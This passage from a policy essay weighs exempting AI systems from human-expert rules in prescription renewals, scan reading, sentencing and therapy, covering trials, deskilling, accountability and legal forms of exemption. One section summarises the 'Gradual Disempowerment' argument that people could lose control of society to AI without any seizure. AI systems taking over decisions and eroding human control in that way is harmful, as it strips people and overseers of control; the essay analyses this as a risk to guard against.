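Other rules have mixed purposes. Illinois, for example, presented its therapy law as protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients. Lobel wants questions of safety and of jobs kept apart. She cites a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, which its supporters presented both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Lobel thinks Governor Newsom was right to veto it, and she would deal with job losses through retraining, taxation and social welfare. Her advice is sensible for someone drafting a new law, but if a legislature openly decides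 to protect jobs, evidence about patients can show only how much the law harms them, not that it defeats its own purpose.

The third premise is false more often than companies might expect, because final-decision rules already let experts use AI assistance and are far more common than human-only rules. For example, the whole procedure in the Swedish mammography trial would need no exemption under a final-decision rule.

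### Whether the advantage is real

Advocates sometimes argue that machines would decide better because human experts decide badly. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument". They accept that people are often biased, inconsistent and slow, but deny that this shows machines would do better. In their view, machines decide in a different way, so they cannot be treated as less flawed versions of human experts. An algorithm for law school admissions might accurately pick the applicants most likely to pass the bar exam and earn a high salary, but pass over people who would have become good public interest lawyers.

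This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from human failings, but it is less effective against Coglianese and Woods, who both insist on comparing humans and AI directly. Woods also sees that the comparison depends on the goal, since a self-driving car that never exceeded five miles an hour would be very safe and useless. So the two sides differ mainly over how often people agree on the goal. For prescription renewals, people do agree that patients should neither run out of tablets nor keep taking ones that harm them. Solove and Matsumi's objection that algorithms discard whatever cannot be turned into numbers is also out of date. A current language model can read a doctor's written notes in full, though it may still weigh them badly.

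A measured advantage can also disappear when people start using the system. Woods cites research by Megan Stevenson, who found that most judges ignored or overruled the risk scores they received before deciding on pretrial release. Warnings may not help either. Solove and Matsumi describe an experiment with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Participants saw the warnings about its limits that Wisconsin's highest court requires judges to see, but the warnings did not significantly affect their decisions.

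Solove and Matsumi take such findings as a reason for much more caution before machines enter the decision at all, whereas Woods suggests that in some settings a machine alone may be safest, a person alone next, and the two together worst, in which case the law might ban the combination. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, however, people with AI generally did better than people without it. Either way, the second premise has to be about patients' outcomes under the procedure that a clinic will actually follow, rather than about the model's score.

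Woods would sometimes accept a machine that is still worse than people, if there is good reason to expect it to overtake them soon. Today's patients would then suffer extra mistakes for the benefit of later ones. Woods cites the Tuskegee syphilis study as a reason Black Americans in particular might distrust medical experiments. The sacrifice is also unnecessary for many decisions. A renewal system, for example, can process real requests alongside a doctor, with nobody acting on its answers, until its record is good enough.

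Exempting "a defined class of cases" carries a further risk, because someone has to sort the cases and may sort some wrongly. In the earlier example of 10,000 renewals, the AI made 285 fewer mistakes than the doctor on the 9,500 routine cases and 100 more on the 500 complicated ones. If one in five complicated cases is wrongly sent to the AI, and the AI gets 30% of those 100 cases wrong, as it did for complicated cases in general, it makes 30 mistakes where the doctor would have made 10. The exemption then prevents 285 routine mistakes but adds 20 serious ones, so it is worthwhile unless a serious mistake is more than about 14 times as bad as a routine one.

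That estimate is probably too optimistic. Complicated cases get missed when they look routine, perhaps because the record omits a recent fall, and the AI is likely to misjudge them for the same reason. If it got all 100 wrong, the exemption would add 90 serious mistakes, and it would do more harm than good if a serious mistake were a little over three times as bad as a routine one. So a regulator should test the sorting of cases as thoroughly as the decisions.

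### When the alternative is no expert

The comparison between AI and human experts changes for people who cannot get an expert at all. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review that people can wait years for a decision from some government bodies. *Spectrum AI* warns that an absolute right to opt out of AI review can backfire because it ignores what the human process is like. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports that proponents see access as a main benefit of chatbots, which have no waiting list and could reach people who get no regular care.

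On this argument, an AI system can deserve an exemption even if it is clearly worse than an expert. Suppose 1,000 people in a region seek therapy and its therapists can treat only 400. Of the people who see a therapist, 60% improve, compared with 30% of those who use an AI system and 20% of those who get no treatment.

| Arrangement | See a therapist | Use the AI | Get nothing | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
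| Human-only rule | 400 | 0 | 600 | 360 |
| AI for those who would get nothing | 400 | 600 | 0 | 420 |
| The same, after half the therapists' posts go | 200 | 800 | 0 | 360 |

In the second arrangement, 60 more people improve and nobody gets worse care than before. In the third, that gain disappears because employers use the AI to save money on therapists. The access argument supports an exemption for people who would otherwise go without care, but the regulator has to monitor the supply of experts. If AI came to replace therapists, comparing it with no care would no longer be fair.

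In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, the bioethicist Karola Kreitmair (2025) rejects the argument as it applies to most meetings between patients and clinicians. Kreitmair replies that staff shortages do not oblige health systems to offer inadequate encounters, and that there may be other ways to relieve the shortages. This is a fair answer to a hospital that could hire more nurses, but it does little for someone who needs help this month.

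### What else might be lost

Taken literally, the fourth premise is nearly always false, because almost any change affects something else. A weaker version, that the other losses are smaller than the gain, is easier to meet. But then someone has to decide how much those losses matter, which trial results cannot settle.

An AI system may help patients on average but harm one group, a loss that can be measured. Woods counts this as perhaps the best reason to be wary of machines. Solove and Matsumi add that a machine repeats its bias in every case, whereas the biases of many separate people partly offset one another. Woods also accepts that people may reasonably refuse to depend on a powerful company even when its product works, since the company could later exploit its position. A time limit on the exemption would reduce this risk, as would requiring clinics to remain able to work without the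 product.

Coglianese and Huq include some of these concerns in their definition of "better" by asking for machine decisions that respect due process, privacy and equality. Lobel's list of things to compare includes how easily people can trace a failure and who is liable for it. Such broad definitions make the fourth premise easier to satisfy but the second harder to prove. No definition of a better outcome settles whether a person should have to answer for the decision, or whether people are owed a human decision however good the machine is.

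### Scan reading

The argument is strongest for reading scans, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows whether a woman had breast cancer when she was screened. Solove and Matsumi themselves distinguish questions that can have a correct answer, such as whether someone committed a crime, from questions that need not, such as how long the sentence should be. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of the first kind.

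People can disagree about how many false alarms are worth one extra cancer found, or how to count slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, but a screening programme can settle those trade-offs before a trial starts. Little else is at stake in the reading, since most women never meet the radiologist who reads their mammogram.

That makes an exemption for assisted use easy to defend wherever a rule would block it. British radiation rules would require an exemption before software could clear normal scans on its own, but the main evidence for that is still missing, because the Swedish trial kept a radiologist on every scan. Later checking would also show whether women whose scans the software cleared began to develop more cancers between screenings, and the programme could then end the exemption. A rise would take a year or two to detect, so the programme should start with a small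 number of women.

### Sentencing

Suppose a man is convicted of his third burglary. One judge thinks the crime deserves two years in prison. Another would give him four, to keep him from burgling more homes. An AI system estimates that he has a 60% chance of reoffending within three years. Even if the estimate is exactly right, it does not show which judge is correct, because they disagree about what punishment is for and, as Solove and Matsumi put it, the right sentence depends on one's theory of punishment.

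The estimate is also hard to check. Whether the man reoffends depends partly on the sentence, which affects whom he meets in prison, what training he gets there and whether anyone employs him afterwards. As with bail, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different decision.

A developer could avoid the dispute by training a system to reproduce judges' past sentences, but "better" would then mean closer to what judges have usually done, including any unfairness in it. A developer could instead design the system to minimize reoffending, but that would adopt the second judge's theory without any legislature having voted for it.

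The proponents disagree here. Lobel cites COMPAS as a success and maintains that shifting to such tools reduces racial bias overall. Coglianese, following Huq, accepts that machines may be unable to match people in making fundamental value choices. Woods argues that an algorithm is the wrong choice if policymakers do not want to say what they are trying to maximise. This puts Woods close to Solove and Matsumi on sentencing.

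The proponents' best remaining argument is consistency. Sunstein has argued that algorithms remove noise, or unwanted variation between judgements. Solove and Matsumi answer that some inconsistency reflects real disagreement about values, and that a uniform rule which is unfair to one group does more harm than scattered unfairness. But a man who serves two extra years because of which judge heard his case has a real grievance. AI could help him without choosing his sentence, by checking that the term is within the legal limits, counting the time he has already served, and flagging a sentence far from those in similar cases for a second judge to review. Only the comparison with similar cases would need an exemption from a strict human-only rule, because it hints at what the sentence should be.

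### Psychotherapy

The therapeutic alliance is a measure of the quality of the relationship between therapist and client. It combines agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment with a personal bond. *From Alliance to Nexus* reports that numerous reviews link a strong alliance to better results across schools of therapy. One explanation is that clients repeat with the therapist the habits that trouble their other relationships, such as appeasing people or withdrawing, and the therapist can then react differently from what they have learned to expect. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* argues that a machine can identify the pattern but cannot be the other person in a mutual and accountable relationship. It also allows that some supportive conversations may not need a strong alliance.

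If the relationship between client and therapist matters only because it helps clients recover, a trial that measures recovery takes it into account, and an AI system that lacked something essential would show worse results. But such a trial would miss any value the relationship has in itself. Kreitmair thinks it has such value. She argues that a good counsellor accepts the client, and that acceptance means something only from someone who could have judged the client and did not. A chatbot can neither judge nor accept a client. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI therapies for social anxiety, notes that a chatbot's inability to judge can be an advantage, because patients who know that nothing is judging them may disclose more. *A bridge, not a destination* reports that users sometimes rate their alliance with a chatbot about as highly as clients rate theirs with a therapist, but that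 they may be projecting human qualities onto the chatbot.

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested the first view. They gave Swedish adults a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to test their fears by facing them. One group received weekly written feedback from a therapist, and another received feedback that a language model had drafted and a psychologist had reviewed. The researchers misled half of each of these groups about where the feedback came from, after participants had consented to possible deception. A third group took the course without feedback, and a fourth waited for treatment.

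On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, people who received AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than people who received human feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial did not show that AI feedback was nearly as good, because the confidence interval ran up to 5.91 points and the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of at most 3.32. They had recruited 263 people instead of the planned 480, and almost half of those receiving feedback did not complete the final questionnaire. Neither the real source of the feedback nor the stated one detectably affected how participants rated the alliance, although 74% of those screened had found human feedback more credible before treatment.

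The trial gives modest support to an assisted exemption for written feedback within a structured course, but little to an exemption for a chatbot that conducts therapy alone. Illinois would probably need to grant an exemption for such feedback, because its law keeps AI's supporting tasks separate from therapeutic communication. The reviewing psychologist altered no messages, but a reviewer is there to catch the rare message that mishandles someone with suicidal thoughts. At the end, 11 participants reported such thoughts, even though the trial had excluded people at significant risk of suicide.

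The trial also complicates the access argument. People who took any version of the course ended 13.6 points better than those still waiting, a large gain. But those who got no feedback did about as well as those who got it from a therapist or the AI, though fewer than half of them answered the final questionnaire. The Illinois law doesn't restrict public self-help materials, so a good course might shorten the wait for some people there with social anxiety without an exemption for AI.

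## Reasons to keep the rule even where AI is better

Lawmakers may want a person to decide for reasons other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a law may expect a person in an automated process to play. Only the first depends mainly on the person reaching better answers than the machine.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What changes if the AI is more accurate |
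|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch mistakes and bias, and allow for facts the system lacks, such as a patient's refusal of blood transfusions | The need shrinks |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | The need remains, but the person gets less practice |
| Justification | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | Little |
| Dignity | Treat the affected person as more than a set of data | Little |
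| Accountability | Bear the legal or moral responsibility | Little |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Nothing |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Nothing |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | The job is in greater danger |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | Little |

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely make clear which role they want the human to play. Without knowing that, a regulator cannot tell what an exemption would remove. For example, a doctor there to catch mistakes needs time with each record, while one there to explain decisions needs to be reachable when a patient asks.

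### Someone who answers for the decision

A doctor who signs a prescription renewal could be sued and lose their licence if the drug injures the patient, so they have a reason to be careful. If an AI system issued the renewal alone, the clinic, the developer and the firm that supplied the patient's data could each blame the others.

A process can go badly wrong when no official looks at the cases, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. Its fraud detection system, MIDAS, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If they did not reply, it accused them of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

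But among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were still wrong. Adding a person helps much less than it should if that person lacks the time or information to review properly. Crootof and colleagues accept that people may fairly bear responsibility when they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise they may become what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events they could not control. Elish also calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it.

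The US Navy's worst accident at sea in forty years shows how a human operator can be blamed when a poorly designed system contributes to an accident. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had switched it to manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Control of the steering then passed from one station to another, and neither helmsman noticed the small on-screen notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

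A final-decision rule can put a doctor in much the same position. A doctor who approves 400 AI-drafted renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If 1% of the drafts are unsafe and the doctor catches half of those, two unsafe renewals get through every day, or about 440 in a working year of 220 days. The doctor is legally responsible for all of them, so the patients' families have someone to sue, but under the rule the doctor still has too little time to prevent the harm.

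The law could instead make whoever controls the risk responsible for it. A clinic that let AI renew prescriptions could name a physician who decides which patients the system may handle, reads reports of its mistakes and can switch it off. The medical board could discipline that physician for neglecting any of these duties. The company could carry insurance that pays injured patients without requiring them to prove which firm was at fault. This arrangement has one weakness, which is that no doctor would fear losing their licence over a particular patient's prescription. But that fear does little good when each case gets 72 seconds, so the need for accountability is a reason to refuse only companies that cannot offer a named physician and insurance.

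### A person who gives reasons and can show mercy

People who lose their housing or their liberty may want someone to hear their side, explain the decision and perhaps make an exception, in addition to getting the correct result. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument for human decision-makers. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, the person matters for what they do, such as noticing unusual circumstances or letting the affected person object.

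Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* describes a case that seems to support such a right. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check using web data wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. But insisting on a human decision can also lead to a worse one. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

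Huq considers four possible justifications for the right to a human decision: the accuracy of decisions across the population; each individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons; the worry that machines give no reasons and don't consider people individually; and harm to others. Huq concludes that none of them justifies the right in general. Human and machine decisions are also less distinct than they seem, since people choose the data and goals from which a machine learns. On Huq's account, a demand for a human decision is a demand about when a person gets involved. The patient whose renewal an AI system refuses wants a doctor involved after the refusal, not only in designing the system.

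Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Huq's right is broader and is meant to cover due process, privacy and discrimination. Someone refused a benefit would challenge the quality of the system instead of asking for an official to decide again.

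This works well when a system treats a whole group unfairly, which an individual appeal is unlikely to expose, but it works less well for Taylor. Calibration describes how a system performs over thousands of cases, and a well-calibrated system can still confuse one woman's record with someone else's. Taylor would have needed a person to look at her file even if the background check had been right for nearly everybody else. A right to have a person correct such errors can exist alongside Huq's, and it doesn't require a person to make the first decision.

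Governments have mostly endorsed this modest version. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose AI ethics guidelines support a right to have people review important AI decisions. The paper distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to have machines excluded entirely from some kinds of decision. The first two are compatible with an autonomous exemption, because the AI can still decide for everyone who does not object, but the third rules one out.

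Mercy is the best argument for the third form. A judge who shows mercy punishes an offender less than the rules allow, perhaps for a reason that nobody foresaw when writing them. A program can recommend a lighter sentence, but it gives up nothing and cannot forgive. If part of the point of a criminal trial is that the community, through one of its members, condemns or spares the offender, then an automated sentence lacks that part, even if it is consistent.

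Human mercy is also erratic. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Crootof (2019) cites a study in which local juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Written reasons offer little protection against this, since no judge would cite the loss in them. Public acceptance is not a decisive argument for the rule either. In experiments that Crootof describes, people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, but where the data came from affected their views far more than who decided.

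These replies support checking judges' sentences, perhaps with AI, more than they support replacing judges. An offender to whom a judge gave an unfairly long sentence after a football match can appeal to another person, who can also show mercy. Mercy is rarely relevant to renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. If the system refuses a renewal, a patient who can quickly reach a doctor has most of what the right to a human decision is supposed to protect.

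### Experts who lose their skills

When an AI system fails, someone has to take over, and that person may be out of practice. The best-known evidence that doctors can lose practice this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the tool.

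*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology (Zhou, 2025), describes a study of 19 doctors who had 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before an AI tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. If AI caused the fall, using it part of the time for a few months reduced the doctors' success at finding adenomas unaided by about a fifth.

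The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed between the two periods it compared could have contributed. Zhou points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it is unclear whether every later examination was randomly assigned. The patients differed too, but the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

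A figure in Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* raises another doubt about how much skill doctors lost. In the later period, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, still below the unaided rate before the tool arrived. Either the tool did not fully make up for the skill doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If they had fewer, part of the fall in the unaided rate would not be due to lost skill.

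A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they gave it up. It found no lasting effect on the share of examinations in which the doctor detected a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
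|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer growths at the end than at the start, five found more and two found about the same number.

Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, but the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients and may have become less watchful on the days without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a real loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes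 a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other evidence is mildly reassuring. In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates held up after they began using AI, and an editorial on the study was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later work, but they studied only six doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the research on diagnosis up to August 2026 and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

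Even so, a regulator should not wait for certainty, because lost professional skills are slow to rebuild. The least burdensome precaution is regular work without AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that experts want such practice along with training and performance monitoring. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which includes requirements for maintaining competence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic checks with the AI switched off. It stresses that the cases must be comparable, since doctors tend to get more help with harder cases, and the difficulty of those cases would otherwise look like lost skill.

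Doctors who practise without AI on real patients miss some adenomas they would have found with it. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a clinic that did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients than if it always used AI. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this but would not exercise a doctor's skill in handling the camera. How much real practice to require therefore depends on how often the AI is likely to be unavailable and how much harm an unpractised doctor would then do.

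Rules that let AI advise human experts do not solve the problem of skill loss. The Polish doctors made every decision themselves while using the tool, and still seem to have done worse afterwards without it. Skill loss is one of the few reasons in this section that counts as strongly against exempting AI assistance as against exempting autonomous AI.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

When thousands of doctors decide separately, they make different mistakes, and a colleague often catches them. If every clinic uses the same AI system, its mistakes are the same everywhere, and a patient who asks another clinic for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer. Suppose doctors handle ten million prescription renewals a year, and 5,000 of them (one in 2,000) involve a rare but dangerous drug interaction. If doctors overlook the interaction 10% of the time, 500 patients get the wrong tablets. If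 the AI system does not recognise it at all, all 5,000 do. The system might still make far fewer mistakes than doctors overall.

Shared mistakes are easier to correct, however, because one update fixes them for every clinic, while teaching thousands of doctors the same lesson takes years. The danger is the harm an AI system's mistakes can do before anyone notices them. A regulator can limit this by starting with few patients and having a different system, or a doctor, check a sample of its decisions.

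*When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 law article by A. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau, describes how medicine could lose the ability to notice errors in AI diagnosis. Once AI diagnosis is clearly better, the standard of care may come to require it, so a doctor who doesn't use it risks a lawsuit. As the systems improve, overruling them becomes risky too, and hospitals come under pressure to hand diagnosis over entirely. Eventually most diagnoses in medical records come from machines. Developers then train new systems on those records, and doctors find it hard to audit the results. The article recommends changing liability rules so that physicians keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

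When AI systems learn from diagnoses made by earlier systems, errors are more likely to persist if no independent test can reveal them. If a system clears a mammogram and a tumour appears a year later, the biopsy result goes into the record whatever the system concluded. Depression has no such test. If AI systems made most depression diagnoses and later systems learned from them, an early tendency to overlook depression in older men could persist for years because the records would seem to confirm it. For such conditions, clinics would need to have clinicians diagnose a random share of patients before seeing any AI output, and mark those diagnoses in the records.

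A similar problem arises in courts, where the standard itself should change. Judge-made law develops because judges occasionally decline to apply an old rule to a new situation, and other judges follow them. Crootof argues that putting legal rules into software makes them harder to change, an effect the article calls technological–legal lock-in. The software learns from past decisions. Judges get used to its recommendations and may face more criticism for departing from them than for following them. Few people notice the programmers' choices, so few campaign to change them.

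An experiment that Crootof describes shows how much those choices matter. Several groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. For the same driving data, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 500 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued an average of 1.5. The program a city adopted would determine how strict the law was in practice, without a vote by the legislature.

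Current language models weaken part of this argument. A court could give one the text of a new judgment on the day it appeared, whereas the systems Crootof had in mind in 2019 needed retraining on new data. Replacing AI judges regularly would also help, and Crootof mentions a proposal to do so every three years. Lock-in can also be useful if a society wants to protect a rule from erosion. But somebody still has to write the first judgment that breaks with an old rule, and a judge who has spent ten years approving AI drafts that apply it may be less likely to do so.

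### Many small exemptions

Each exemption application concerns one task, but a state may receive hundreds. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments respond to people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people's work. As AI replaces that work, governments and companies have less need to keep people satisfied. Losing control in one area makes losing it in others more likely, since whoever gains economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. They warn that the result could be irreversible.

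Requiring human experts can make it harder for a government to abuse its power. A government that wants to detain its critics needs judges who will sign the orders, and some will refuse. Doctors can also refuse to certify healthy dissidents as insane. If AI systems made these decisions, the government would need to control only those systems.

Many small exemptions could together bring about this outcome. Letting software renew blood-pressure tablets does not bring a society noticeably closer to it, so refusing the application would harm patients while doing almost nothing to prevent the danger. This argument is sound for a single case, but it applies equally well to every case. If each exemption moved half a percent of a state's reserved decisions to AI, 200 of them would move all the decisions, and nobody would ever have approved the total.

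This concern is hard to weigh in a single application for an exemption, and a regulator that tried would probably refuse applications almost at random. A legislature can address the combined effect of many exemptions. It could require a public register of every decision that AI makes alone, set expiry dates so that control returns to people unless an exemption is renewed, and vote before AI takes over a whole category of decisions. It should also pay more attention to what the decisions do than to how many there are. Automating a million renewals would leave people's control over the state almost unchanged, but automating a few hundred decisions a year about whom to detain would reduce it much more, even if the system were more accurate than the judges.

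### Protecting jobs

Illinois named job protection as one aim of its therapy law. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation worked on the Act with lawmakers and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members the Act protects from competition. The department's example of harm was a chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. That is a good reason to keep such chatbots away from clients, but not to stop therapists from using AI advice.

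Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, in which a person's presence matters more than anything they contribute. They note that other professions, including doctors, fighter pilots, lawyers and legal academics, also argue for a continued human role. A profession's self-interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make its arguments wrong.

The aim goes beyond self-interest, though. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom they cite, argues that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, because meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. If their work disappeared, therapists who trained for years would lose a source of self-worth as well as their income, and a town would lose people with the standing to speak up about how its clinics treat patients.

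Banning a better treatment to keep therapists employed puts the burden on people with depression, who are worse placed to bear it than most taxpayers. A tax to support displaced therapists would spread the burden over everyone who earns an income. The ban also does little to protect jobs where there are too few therapists. In the earlier example of a region short of therapists, the AI system took no work from them until employers cut half their posts. An exemption could therefore require employers to keep those posts while they use the system.

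That would not satisfy a legislature that wants therapists to treat everyone eventually and sees AI as a way to avoid paying to train more of them. Such a choice is legitimate, and legislatures protect farmers and small shops in similar ways, but the legislature should defend it as a choice about jobs.

### Which reasons defeat an exemption

A reason for keeping the rule justifies refusing an exemption if only having a person decide every case would serve its purpose. If a less demanding arrangement would also serve that purpose, the reason only justifies making that arrangement a condition of the exemption. Which of these applies depends on the decision as well as the reason, and it often differs between exemptions that let experts use AI and exemptions that let AI decide alone.

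Most of these reasons no longer hold for an assisted exemption, because the expert still answers for the decision, can explain it and show mercy, and keeps a job. Skill loss and shared mistakes remain, but regular unaided work helps with both. If doctors decided a randomly chosen tenth of the 9,500 routine prescriptions in the earlier example without AI, and the AI renewed the rest, the exemption would prevent about 257 mistakes instead of 285. Patients in that tenth would get the same care as everyone gets under the rule. The doctors would stay in practice, and the clinic could regularly compare their decisions with the AI's and would keep collecting records that no AI had influenced.

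That example concerns an autonomous exemption. Conditions on such an exemption can also address much of the concern about routine renewals. A company would need insurance, a named physician with the power to stop the system, a quick way for patients who object to reach a doctor, and a plan for system failures. An applicant that could not provide these should not get the exemption, however accurate its system.

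Sentencing is different because insurance and appeals cannot turn an automated prison sentence into a judgment by a member of the community. If a sentence should be such a judgment, greater accuracy does not justify automating it. The concern about control is a further reason to keep the rule, because sentencing is one of the powers that a bad government would most like to exercise without needing anyone's consent. Together, these reasons rule out an exemption for autonomous AI sentencing, but they leave room for AI that helps a judge notice an unusually harsh sentence.

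Therapy falls in between. Some clients want above all to recover, and others want a person to understand them. If all clients were in the first group, the conditions for renewals would be almost sufficient. A rule that made everyone see a human therapist would fail that group. Letting clients choose is the natural way to serve both groups, but it works only if an exemption leaves enough therapists for those who want one.

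## Legal forms an exemption can take

A company with an accurate system, insurance and a named physician still needs an exemption from someone with the legal power to grant one. An exemption can take six main forms.

| Form | Who grants it | What stays in force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception in the statute | The legislature | The rule, for everyone outside the exception | The legislature repeals it, or its expiry date passes |
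| Case-by-case waiver | An agency with statutory power to waive the rule | The rule for everyone else, and every law the waiver does not name | Its term runs out, or the agency withdraws it |
| Promise not to enforce | The agency or prosecutor that would bring the case | The rule itself, even for the company | Its term runs out, the company breaks its terms, or officials change policy |
| Sandbox that modifies the rule | A minister or regulator, under powers from the legislature | Every rule the sandbox does not modify | Its end date arrives, or the regulator stops the trial |
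| Licence for the AI | A licensing board with statutory power to license software | The standard of care, malpractice law and the board's power to discipline | The licence expires, or the board revokes it |
| Amendment | The legislature | Whatever the new text keeps | The legislature amends the law again |

A statutory exception covers anyone who fits its description, without an application. The Illinois therapy law exempts religious counselling and peer support this way. An exception suits an activity that is easy to describe and changes little. If Illinois exempted "AI tools that detect emotions as accurately as a therapist", every vendor could decide for itself that its tool qualified. With a waiver, the vendor would have to prove that first, but the Illinois department that enforces the law has no power to grant one.

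The difference between a waiver and a promise not to enforce matters most when a patient is harmed. A company with a waiver can lawfully let its AI renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. If the company has only a promise, the renewal still breaks the law, but one agency has agreed not to enforce it. The patient's lawyer can cite the breach in a malpractice suit, another agency can bring its own case, and an insurer may refuse to pay. Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements are promises of this kind. They are faster to arrange because the legislature does not have to rewrite each rule.

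The word "sandbox" covers several of these forms. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a UK government guide for businesses, distinguishes regulatory sandboxes, which modify or suspend legal requirements for a limited time, from advisory ones, which give guidance within the existing rules but no exemption.

### Why clearing a device does not license it

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device for a stated use, but the states decide who may practise medicine. A company whose AI system has passed a safety review may therefore still need a state's permission before the system can practise medicine.

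Since 2018 the FDA has allowed the sale of a system, first called IDx-DR, that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. Licensing law has not been much of an obstacle, because a clinician orders the test and decides what to do about the result, as with a blood test. A system that issued prescriptions by itself would replace that clinician.

The FDA also answers a different question from a licensing board. Most new devices reach the market because the agency finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, so it may never consider whether patients do as well with the new device as they would with a doctor.

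Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones. A company could argue that this overrides a state licensing law when the FDA has cleared a system to work alone. The argument is weak because licensing laws cover everyone who practises medicine and don't single out any device. Courts have also been readier to override state law for devices that went through the FDA's full approval process than for those it only cleared.

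### Britain's AI Growth Lab

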